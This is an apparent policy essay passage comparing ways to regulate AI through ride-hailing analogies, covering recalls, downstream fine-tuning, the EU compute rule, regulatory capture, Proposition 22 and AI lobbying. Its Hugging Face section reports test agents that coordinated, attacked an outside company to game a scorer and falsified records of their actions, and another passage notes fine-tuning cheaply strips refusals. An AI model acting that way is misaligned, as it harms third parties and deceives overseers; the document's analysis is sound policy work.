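Anderson and Davis have the best measure of how much people used the service, so their finding on deaths deserves more weight than findings based on launch dates. The average effect of zero doesn't refute the San Francisco result, since the effect can differ between a small town and a crowded downtown. Even if every car meets every federal standard, whether ride-hailing raises or lowers deaths depends on how many drunk people leave their cars at home and how many extra cars are on the road.

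AI services can cause cumulative harm too. An applicant rejected by one employer because its hiring tool marks down career gaps can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in her field use the same tool, she may get the same score everywhere, even though each employer has turned down only one candidate. An inspector who visited the employers one at a time could miss this pattern, but the firm that sells the tool could see it, much as Uber can count its cars.

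### Recalled cars still carrying passengers

Some harms do start in the car, and the rules on cars don't always prevent them. Consumer Reports (2019), an American consumer magazine, checked the identification numbers of 93,958 ride-hailing cars in New York City and the county around Seattle against recall records. About one in six of the cars (15,175) had at least one unrepaired safety recall, and one Hyundai Sonata had eight. In 1,274 cars, the unrepaired recall was for Takata airbags, which can explode and throw metal at drivers and passengers.

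The rate for Uber and Lyft cars was about the same as for private cars, so paying a company for a ride did not make passengers any safer in this respect. Traditional for-hire vehicles in New York, such as taxis and limousines, did worse, at 23.6%. Consumer Reports could not tell whether any of the defects had hurt a passenger.

Several parties could have acted on the Sonata, but the rules required little of most of them. The federal regulator could order the manufacturer to recall the car but had no direct authority over Uber or Lyft. New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars had to pass three inspections a year, but the inspectors did not check for recalls. California's 19-point inspection did not cover recalls either. New York's taxi commission looked up recalls and sent reminders to owners. Its spokesman told Insurance Journal that it did not penalise anyone because it relied on outside data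 that might not stand up in court, and because some owners were waiting six months for a dealer to get the parts.

Uber blocked recalled cars only if the recall came with a "do not drive" warning, as a small fraction of recalls do. Lyft left recalls to its drivers, then adopted a similar ban after the article appeared. Both companies already had the information to check every car. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said they could have no recalled cars "at the push of a button". California had recently required Turo and Getaround, through which people rent out their own cars, to check for recalls, but the law did not cover ride-hailing.

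Under a ban on recalled cars, a driver waiting six months for an airbag would have lost six months' income because a manufacturer hadn't made enough parts. The ride-hailing company could keep the car off the road, but only the manufacturer could repair the defect, so regulating only one of them would have left part of the problem unsolved.

The same gap can exist between a developer and the firms that use its models. Suppose a developer finds that its open-weight model leaks private data and publishes a corrected version. If the recruitment-software firm runs its own copy of the old version, someone there has to notice the correction and install it. The employer who uses the hiring tool probably doesn't know which model it contains.

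### Models that change after release

So far the downstream firm has only failed to fix something. It can also make a model more dangerous than it was when the developer released it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe two ways this happens. (Anderljung was also the lead author of the 2023 case for regulating models.)

A downstream developer can weaken a model's safeguards. The original developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, for example, but fine-tuning can cheaply undo that training while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's paid service so that it would follow harmful instructions. Another team found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The recruitment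 firm that trains its rented model on past hiring decisions could weaken the model's safeguards this way without knowing it.

A downstream developer can also add abilities to a model by training it further, giving it tools or connecting it to other software. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others that measured these gains as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original model's training compute.

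Williams and colleagues found verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. They think it plausible that people used modified image models to make some of the fake pornography and political disinformation that the press has covered, but they have no proof. Many people could cause such harm, though. At the time of their paper, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others.

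Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the problem. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, which would let it act against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are thousands of these firms, many are start-ups, and a firm that only rents a model may not have enough access to test it properly.

A government could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk. The developer could check who its customers are, restrict what they may change, test its model with likely modifications, and leave a safety margin in case someone makes the model more capable. Only a few large companies would have to comply, and many of them already do some of this. But a nervous developer might ban useful modifications or monitor customers closely. Most of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

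The remaining choice is to pass no new rules, publish voluntary guidance and rely on tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone's carelessness. This avoids burdening firms that do no harm, but a victim may struggle to find out what the developer did, and court decisions take years.

They recommend starting with guidance, then adding duties on original developers, and regulating downstream developers only if harm from modified models accumulates. Even then, the rules would cover a firm only if it modified a model that the law already regulates, and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. A warning from the original developer would be one such reason. A covered firm would register with the regulator and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

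Voluntary measures have had limited success for open-weight models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in their documentation or licence. About 61% had standard open-source licences that permit almost any use, so a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Even where such a list is binding, developers often have no practical way to find out what people do with the copies they download.

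### The EU's one-third rule and the stretched limousine

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the EU's general compute thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A firm that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own changes to the model.

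Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The firm would become a provider of the model only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of that, or 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, it uses 9 × 10^23 operations, about one thirty-third of the limit. Even if the firm didn't know the original figure and used the fallback limit, it would be well below it.

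By Davidson's measure, that 1% could still improve the model as much as several times the original training would have, and removing safeguards can take even less. The rule therefore exempts almost every small firm, as the Commission intended, but it measures the effort that went into a change, which doesn't reliably show how dangerous the change is. The recruitment firm keeps its duties as the provider of a hiring tool either way, but the rule can miss dangers that don't depend on selling a product for a listed use, such as a modified model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

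Under American car law, a company that stretches a new saloon into a limousine before its first sale has to add a second label next to the manufacturer's. The label names the company and certifies that the altered car still meets every federal standard that the work affected. Painting the car or fitting new mirrors doesn't require a second label. After the first sale, dealers, repair shops and rental companies may not knowingly disable a safety device that the manufacturer installed to meet a standard.

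Car law therefore depends on what was changed, while the EU's rule depends on how much computing the change took. A garage that cuts out a seat belt breaks the law, even though the job takes a tiny fraction of the work of building the car. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI models, based on whether someone knowingly altered a model's safeguards. It would be harder to apply, because a seat belt is easy to identify and a tendency to refuse dangerous requests is spread through billions of parameters. The ban on disabling safety devices also doesn't cover owners who work on their own cars, just as a duty on companies would do little about someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model at home.

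### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these cases, the product had already reached someone other than its maker, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents carried out the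 attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The team relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it says these tools are often unreliable. It also missed a small fraction of the agents' messages.

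Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

A rule that requires tests before a model's release would not have prevented the break-in, because the break-in happened during such a test. A developer could have prevented it by isolating the agents properly, removing the impossible tasks and watching what the agents were doing. These measures concern how a company runs its laboratory, so supporters of company-based regulation can fairly cite the case. But a law on models can also impose such duties, as SB 1047 would have done and as the EU does for its upper tier.

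METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. These findings are relevant to whether OpenAI had to report the incident under California's SB 53. The agents tried to deceive, but mainly to get a passing score, and it is debatable whether that showed the higher risk of catastrophe that the law requires for a report.

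State officials used their general powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). In August, Alabama ordered OpenAI to answer questions about what *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) called a "complete lack of oversight". California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

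The claim does not depend on how much compute OpenAI used or what it planned to sell. If California wins, companies will know they can be liable for careless testing even when no AI statute covers it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm. The court can decide what OpenAI should have done in July, and other laboratories will have to work out how much of that applies to them.

### Suing the supplier of a part

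Lawsuits can also test whether the company that supplied a service's technology is responsible for harm the service causes. Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company behind the app and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. Character.AI's founders had developed chatbots at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google hired them back and paid to license the company's technology.

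One of Garcia's arguments treated Google as the supplier of a component. In American product law, a company that sells a sound part is usually not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. For example, a brake maker isn't liable for a car that rolls over because its body is too tall. The supplier may be liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and the combination made the product defective.

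In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway rejected Google's request to dismiss the claim, finding that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into the app. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The companies did not publish the terms, and no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

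The ruling leaves most developers in a different position from Google, which had an unusually close connection with Character.AI through the founders, the technology and the money. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of customers on standard terms, without helping any of them design a product, has a much better defence. Colorado's new law on automated decisions makes a similar distinction in cases of discrimination.

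The rule on components also gives developers a reason to keep their distance from customers. A developer that works closely with the recruitment firm could help it avoid unfair rejections, but would then look more like a participant in the design, so it may be safer in court if it sells access and asks no questions. A statutory duty to give customers the information they need, such as the one the EU places on every provider of a general-purpose model, can counteract this because it applies however little the developer works with its customers.

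### Reading the evidence

Supporters of use-based regulation can point to the congestion, the road deaths and the unrepaired recalls, none of which a stricter car standard would have prevented. They can also point out that Hugging Face's own defences stopped the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending the targets of attacks would predict. The weakness in their argument is that Hugging Face is a well-equipped technology company, whereas a small hospital might not have noticed a similar break-in for weeks.

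Supporters of model-based regulation find more support in the research on fine-tuning. If safeguards can be removed as easily as Williams and colleagues describe, then what a model can do matters more than what its developer has trained it to refuse, and someone should assess its capabilities before its parameters are released to everyone. The same research weakens the case for using training compute as the trigger for regulation, as these supporters prefer, because modifications that take little compute can make a model far more capable than its training compute suggests.

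For supporters of company-based regulation, the break-in is the best evidence so far that a laboratory can cause harm before it has a product. Ride-hailing should make them cautious, though, because regulating the right party does little good if the law doesn't require it to deal with the harm in question. California regulated Uber and Lyft as companies from 2013, but San Francisco's traffic still got worse because the permit's 28 rules dealt mostly with drivers, cars and insurance.

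On this evidence, the duty to prevent a harm should go to whoever can see the danger in time and stop it, and that party differs from one harm to the next. Uber could have blocked the recalled Sonata, and only OpenAI could have isolated its agents. Preventing a hiring tool's unfair scores is mainly up to the firm that built the tool and the employer that uses it. Supporters of a single trigger would have to show that one kind of harm is so much worse or more common than the others that the law should be built around it.

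Better investigations would help to decide that. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR called after the break-in for independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents. The researchers would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. If similar agents misbehave wherever they run, the fault lies largely in the training, which strengthens the case for rules on the model. The case for supervising the company is stronger if the agents misbehave only when it isolates them badly.

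To settle the dispute over modified models, governments would have to investigate serious AI harms and record each time whether someone had altered the model, who did it, and what it cost. At present they can count the models on Hugging Face but not the people who use each one or what they use it for. Economists studying ride-hailing had a similar problem when they had only launch dates. Their estimates of its effect on road deaths conflicted until Anderson and Davis could count the trips.

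## Who ends up shaping the rules

Companies have a strong reason to influence the rules they must follow. Regulatory capture occurs when their influence leads the rules to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense.

The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) An industry can ask the government for money, control over who enters the market, limits on rival products, or fixed prices. The drawback of money is that it attracts new firms, which then share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised what consumers paid by about $5 billion a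 year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake will hire lobbyists and pay for campaigns. Stigler offered the plausible conjecture that an industry with a few large firms can raise more money for this than one with many small firms, whose members are tempted to let the others pay.

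George Stigler had some good evidence. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. His study of when states began to license barbers, nurses and other occupations was weaker, since more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his paper's faults.

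### What a taxi medallion was worth

New York's taxis fit the theory well. Since 1937 a yellow cab has needed a medallion, a metal plate on the bonnet that is also a licence its owner can sell. The city fixed the number of medallions, which stayed a little below 12,000 for half a century and was only a little over 13,000 when Uber arrived. Other cars could carry passengers who booked ahead, but only medallion cabs could pick up people hailing from the kerb in the busiest parts of Manhattan.

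A cap of this kind turns a licence into an investment. Suppose a medallion earns its owner $50,000 a year after all costs, including the driver's pay, and buyers accept a 5% return. They will pay $1 million for it. If new competition cuts the yearly income to $10,000, the medallion is worth $200,000. Someone who borrowed $700,000 to buy it now owes $500,000 more than it is worth.

Actual prices fell by about that much. Medallions sold for more than $1 million at their peak, around 2014. By 2017, ride-hailing cars outnumbered the city's taxis four to one, and a medallion was worth about a fifth of its 2013 price.

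People who had bought medallions early and sold near the top gained most from the cap. Fleet owners, who leased cabs to drivers by the shift, also did well, as did the lenders and the city, which auctioned new medallions and taxed private sales. A driver who bought in 2014 gained nothing, because the price already included the profit the cap would bring. Many of the late buyers were immigrants who had borrowed most of the money, and they bore much of the loss when prices fell. The New York Times reported in 2019 that reckless lending had inflated the price, so Uber accounts for only part of the fall. In November 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee loans that the main lender would cut to $170,000, with payments of about $1,100 a month. Lenders took part of the loss, and taxpayers took on the risk of further defaults.

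### The newcomer and the 40 cities

Taxi owners failed to keep Uber out of most places, although Stigler's theory seems to predict that they would succeed. They were organised, knew their regulators and had a great deal to lose. *Uber Über Regulation*, a study of the 40 largest cities in the United States, found that regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 31 of them. Existing interest groups limited acceptance somewhat, but regulators seldom took harsh action, even against companies that were operating illegally.

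The study's explanation follows most of Stigler's reasoning but differs on who benefits. Passengers had always stood to gain from more cars and lower fares, but no single passenger had enough at stake to organise the rest. Uber had enough at stake, and it could reach all of them through its app at almost no cost. In July 2015, while New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, was considering a cap on ride-hailing cars, Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" option to its app that showed waits of 25 minutes. Within a week the administration had dropped the plan. New York adopted a cap in August 2018, so such a campaign could delay a cap without permanently preventing it.

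Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe the regulation of Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts as a two-step process. Uber first disregarded the taxi rules, which stayed on the books. When governments then moved to regulate it, the political contest produced separate rules for ride-hailing on terms that Uber could accept, such as California's 2013 permit. They call this challenger capture because the newcomer shaped the rules, whereas in Stigler's account the established industry usually does.

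Drivers and passengers had little power of their own in these contests. They depended on Uber or the taxi industry to speak for them, and each did so when it suited its own interests. Passengers wanted roughly what Uber wanted, but drivers often didn't. Drivers took their complaints about pay and employment to court, where they had not succeeded by 2018.

Not every win for Uber counts as regulatory capture. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026), in *How to Manage the Wolf in the Fold*, quote a definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, under which an industry must turn regulation away from the public interest by its own intent and action. Letting people book a car when the cap on taxis had left them without a ride doesn't obviously meet that test. One could equally say that the 31 cities escaped an older capture by taxi owners. The terms on which Uber employed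 its drivers are a much stronger example of capture.

Uber also used more ordinary means of influence. It hired former officials, including David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, and built a network of local lobbyists. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud add that it paid prominent economists for studies it hoped would influence regulation. In 2016, before a Chicago vote on licensing their drivers, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the city. They made a similar threat in Austin and left after losing a referendum there.

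### Proposition 22

The largest campaign was over whether drivers were employees. In 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Dynamex*, a case about a delivery firm, that the state's wage rules would presume a worker to be an employee. To treat a worker as a contractor, a company had to prove that the worker was free from its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an independent trade of the same kind. Uber would have struggled to show that driving passengers was outside its usual business. In 2019 the legislature passed AB5, which extended the test to the rest of the state's labour code.

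The companies had asked for a new category of worker between employee and contractor. When the legislature refused, Uber and several other ride-hailing and delivery firms wrote their own law and put it to voters in November 2020 as Proposition 22. They spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, mostly labour unions. About 59% of voters approved the measure.

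Proposition 22 made drivers independent contractors and guaranteed them 120% of the minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", which runs from accepting a request to completing it and excludes waiting for the next one. In 2024 California's minimum wage was $16, so the guarantee was $19.20 per engaged hour. A driver who is out for ten hours and waits for three of them is guaranteed $134.40 for the other seven, or $13.44 for each hour out. The companies must also pay 30 cents per engaged mile towards the driver's costs. Drivers can earn more than the guarantee, but a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley's labour centre found that most in the state earned less than an employee on the minimum wage would.

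California's official voter guide included a warning that recent legislation might force drivers into set shifts. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud call that inaccurate, since no law requires an employer to impose fixed hours. They openly advocate stronger protection for workers, but the statutes support them on this point. In their view, the state government helped the companies by printing a misleading claim that it could have corrected.

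The drafters also made the law very hard to change. An amendment must further the law's purpose and win seven-eighths of each house, which is 70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators, so six senators can block it.

Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 in court, and a trial judge struck down the whole measure in 2021. In 2023 an appeal court restored nearly all of it, but removed a clause that treated any law letting an organisation bargain for drivers as an amendment. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. A year later the state, the companies and the Service Employees International Union struck a deal, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. Drivers may now form a union while remaining contractors, and the companies carry much less insurance. That insurance had been one of the main protections in the 2013 permit. Passengers benefit from it,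 but only the state represented them in the negotiation.

British Columbia, which kept ride-hailing out until 2020, reached a different result. Since September 2024 the province has classed the drivers as employees, with cover for injuries at work but fewer rights than most employees. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud credit the government's control of the timing and the public debate. But the delay hurt passengers in Vancouver, and it happened partly because the taxi industry, an older interest group, was better organised.

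### The charge that licences protect the leaders

Critics of model-based regulation expect the large AI developers to do what the medallion owners did. They have suspected this since May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most powerful models. A licence that a start-up couldn't get would leave the market to the companies that already had one.

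Critics made the same charge against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in December 2026, after he published a long account of his own lobbying. As 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports, he wrote that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, written most of the letter to the legislature proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. Critics online asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law. Some said his real aim was to hold back open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's.

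Rules can have that effect without any bad motive. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, describes how Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague of Stigler's, revised the theory. Rules that improve safety can still favour large firms, because large firms bear the cost more easily. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies manage it better than small innovators. After the banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the business. If testing, paperwork and audits cost an AI developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

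The developers reply that the laws they support leave small firms alone. That is true of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose fullest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions are unsurprising given Stigler's own evidence that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries got an allowance equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%.

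Amodei also says that the big companies hated SB 1047 and that the bill would almost certainly fail unless one of them was at least neutral. After California passed SB 53, he says, Anthropic worked for stronger laws in five other states and played a key part in Illinois. Anthropic would have little reason to ask for yearly audits of itself if it only wanted to keep out rivals.

The reply is convincing for the laws now in force, but it would be less convincing for a licence to release a model. A licence that required developers to check their customers or withdraw a faulty model would exclude open-weight models, whatever the developer's size. Regulators might still be right to require such a licence for a model that could help build a biological weapon, but they should expect firms with closed models to argue for requiring it more widely.

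### The leaked Anthropic bill

Safety advocates make the opposite charge, that developers want one weak national law to replace stronger state laws. Their best evidence is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, check developers' models and report any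 imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

In return, the bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

Critics found the draft weaker on two points than the main bipartisan bill already in the House. It set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it made blocking a model much harder. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that passing it could prevent a stronger law later.

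Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants. The draft took its damage thresholds directly from California law. He argued that courts should apply a real standard before the government halts a product, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

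Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, thought the reply missed the main problem, which is that some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. He therefore wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory.

Amodei later conceded that the wording on preemption was too broad and that his team should not have packaged the text like a complete bill. He also said he had never read it, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. That defence is hard to accept in full, since a draft can influence a committee whether or not its sponsor has read it. The episode is also in tension with his account of the states. Anthropic says it helped to pass the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, but its own draft would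 have overridden the states on outside evaluation, among other subjects.

The leak shows what Anthropic was prepared to accept from Congress. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the company had to promise changes within days and no law resulted. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's public proposals have also been received coolly outside his company.

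### Campaign money on both sides

Stigler wrote that an industry obtains regulation by providing votes and resources, and AI companies have provided a lot of money. The industry's largest political network is Leading the Future, which favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its lead committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In 2025 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz added another $25 million early in 2026.

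Those gifts, from four people, come to $75 million. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies, puts the lead committee's total at $75.1 million, so nearly all of its money came from those four. When four people can pay for an industry's campaign, the industry doesn't have to worry about members who don't contribute.

The opposing network, Public First, supports stronger safety rules. Its parent organisation received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $26.3 million of election spending by Leading the Future up to 22 June, $18.9 million by Public First and $1.9 million by Meta. The total, $47.1 million, is close to the $43.3 million that OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks campaign money,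 had counted for congressional races by mid-July, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Citation Needed's later count for Leading the Future is $37.6 million.

These figures are minimums. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its committees have reported only $80.8 million, and one of the affiliates is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

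By Citation Needed's July count, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and another $8 million opposing Democrats. One of the Democrats it opposed was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and lost his congressional primary despite support from Public First. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by that point in the season, 25 had won their primaries. But networks tend to back likely winners, and Axios found no candidate who was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

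### Which target is easiest to capture

A rule on models or on the companies that train them involves only a handful of firms, and Stigler thought this situation was the most favourable to industry. Each firm can afford a legal team, and regulators depend on the firms for information. California already lets each company write its own safety framework, and the EU has only a few dozen people to evaluate models. Uber and Lyft similarly had most of the American ride-hailing market between them, and together with a few delivery firms they could spend $200 million to get a law of their own.

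However, AI developers disagree about what to ask for, whereas Uber and Lyft wanted the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI's president are funding opposite sides in the same elections. This split may not last, and if the developers settle on one national bill that suits them all, nobody with comparable funds will be left to oppose it.

Use-based regulation spreads the rules across many regulators, so an industry would have to capture each one separately. The ride-hailing record gives reason to doubt that this protects much against capture. Taxi owners had strong influence in New York and Vancouver without needing any elsewhere, because each local regulator dealt mainly with one local industry. Uber then won city by city, and could appeal to the state legislature where a city held out. The comparison is limited because bank and medical regulators are much stronger than city taxi commissions.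 Still, each would hear mostly from the firms in its own field, and few reporters would be watching.

Businesses can get their way even when there are many of them. Colorado's first AI law covered employers, lenders and landlords, the kind of dispersed group that Stigler expected to struggle to influence regulation, yet the legislature dropped the duties they disliked most. The rejected applicants those duties would have protected are even more dispersed, and had only consumer groups to speak for them.

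A single company licence gives an industry one regulator to influence, and California's ride-hailing permit is the closest test of that risk. The permit system resisted industry influence better than one might expect. In 2013 the companies didn't get the Public Utilities Commission to drop its rules on driver checks and car inspections. The commission also set no limit on how many companies could hold a permit, so the permit never became a barrier to entry. No permit was worth $1 million, so no company had an investment to protect by keeping others out. When the companies faced a cost they couldn't accept, they went to the voters instead of the commission.

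The medallion and the permit were both licences, but they differed because the number of medallions was capped. An AI licence open to any company that meets a published standard is much less likely to protect the leading firms than one that an agency grants at its discretion to a limited number of firms. This is true whether the licence covers a model or a company. Company-based rules have one advantage here, because a spending or revenue threshold automatically exempts small rivals, while a compute threshold can catch a small firm that trains one large model.

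How a law can be amended deserves as much attention as whether it targets models or services. New York could change the number of medallions through ordinary politics, and it capped ride-hailing cars in 2018, three years after dropping the idea. California can change Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths vote in both houses of the legislature or another vote of the people. Congress could similarly lock in weak AI rules, without a supermajority clause, by passing a law that bars states from adopting stronger ones.

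## Which government makes the rules

In American car law, the subject of a rule also determines who may write it. The federal government sets vehicle standards, which states may copy but not change, and the states govern how people drive. The EU divides AI oversight in a similar way, with the European Commission supervising providers of general-purpose models and national authorities supervising most high-risk uses, such as hiring tools. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed a similar division, in which the federal government would take over regulating how models are developed and the states would keep regulating how they are used.

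If Congress adopts that division, supporters of use-based regulation could still get most of what they want from the states, while supporters of model-based regulation would depend on Congress, which might write strong rules, weak rules or none.

Congress never took over ride-hailing, but many states took it over from their cities. Austin, the capital of Texas, had the most public fight.

### Austin's fingerprint rule

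Austin let Uber and Lyft operate under temporary rules from 2014. In December 2015 the city council voted 9–2 for permanent rules requiring drivers to pass a fingerprint-based criminal check. Drivers who had passed were to account for a quarter of the companies' driving by May 2016 and 99% by February 2017.

The companies already checked drivers by name. A private firm used the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number to search court records and sex offender registries. In a fingerprint check, officials compare the applicant's prints with state and FBI arrest records.

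Supporters of the rule argued that a name check fails when an applicant gives somebody else's name. Houston, which also required fingerprints, reported a driver who had passed a company's check although his prints led to 24 aliases and an active arrest warrant. Massachusetts ran its own checks in 2017 and rejected 8,206 of the 70,789 drivers whom the companies had approved. Those rejections are good evidence that the companies let through people whom a state would refuse, but they give little support to fingerprinting, because Massachusetts searched by name too. Lyft also pointed out that the law stopped its background-check firm from looking back more than seven years, a limit that didn't apply to the state.

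The companies replied that the FBI's files are incomplete. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, estimated in 2013 that about half of the arrest records in them don't show how the case ended, so a driver whose charges a court dismissed could look like a criminal. Such errors would deny jobs to Black and Hispanic Americans more often, because police arrest them at higher rates. Maryland's Public Service Commission considered the same dispute in December 2016 and let the companies keep their own checks if they improved them.

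All of this evidence concerns who fails each kind of check, and none of it shows whether passengers were safer in cities that took fingerprints, which Austin's voters would have wanted to know. The companies' claim that they couldn't operate under such a rule was weaker, since New York City had long fingerprinted Uber's drivers and Uber also stayed in Houston. A more plausible objection was that the rule would deter some drivers, because many people drive for only a few hours a week and some won't sign up if they have to make an appointment first.

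### The referendum and the state's answer

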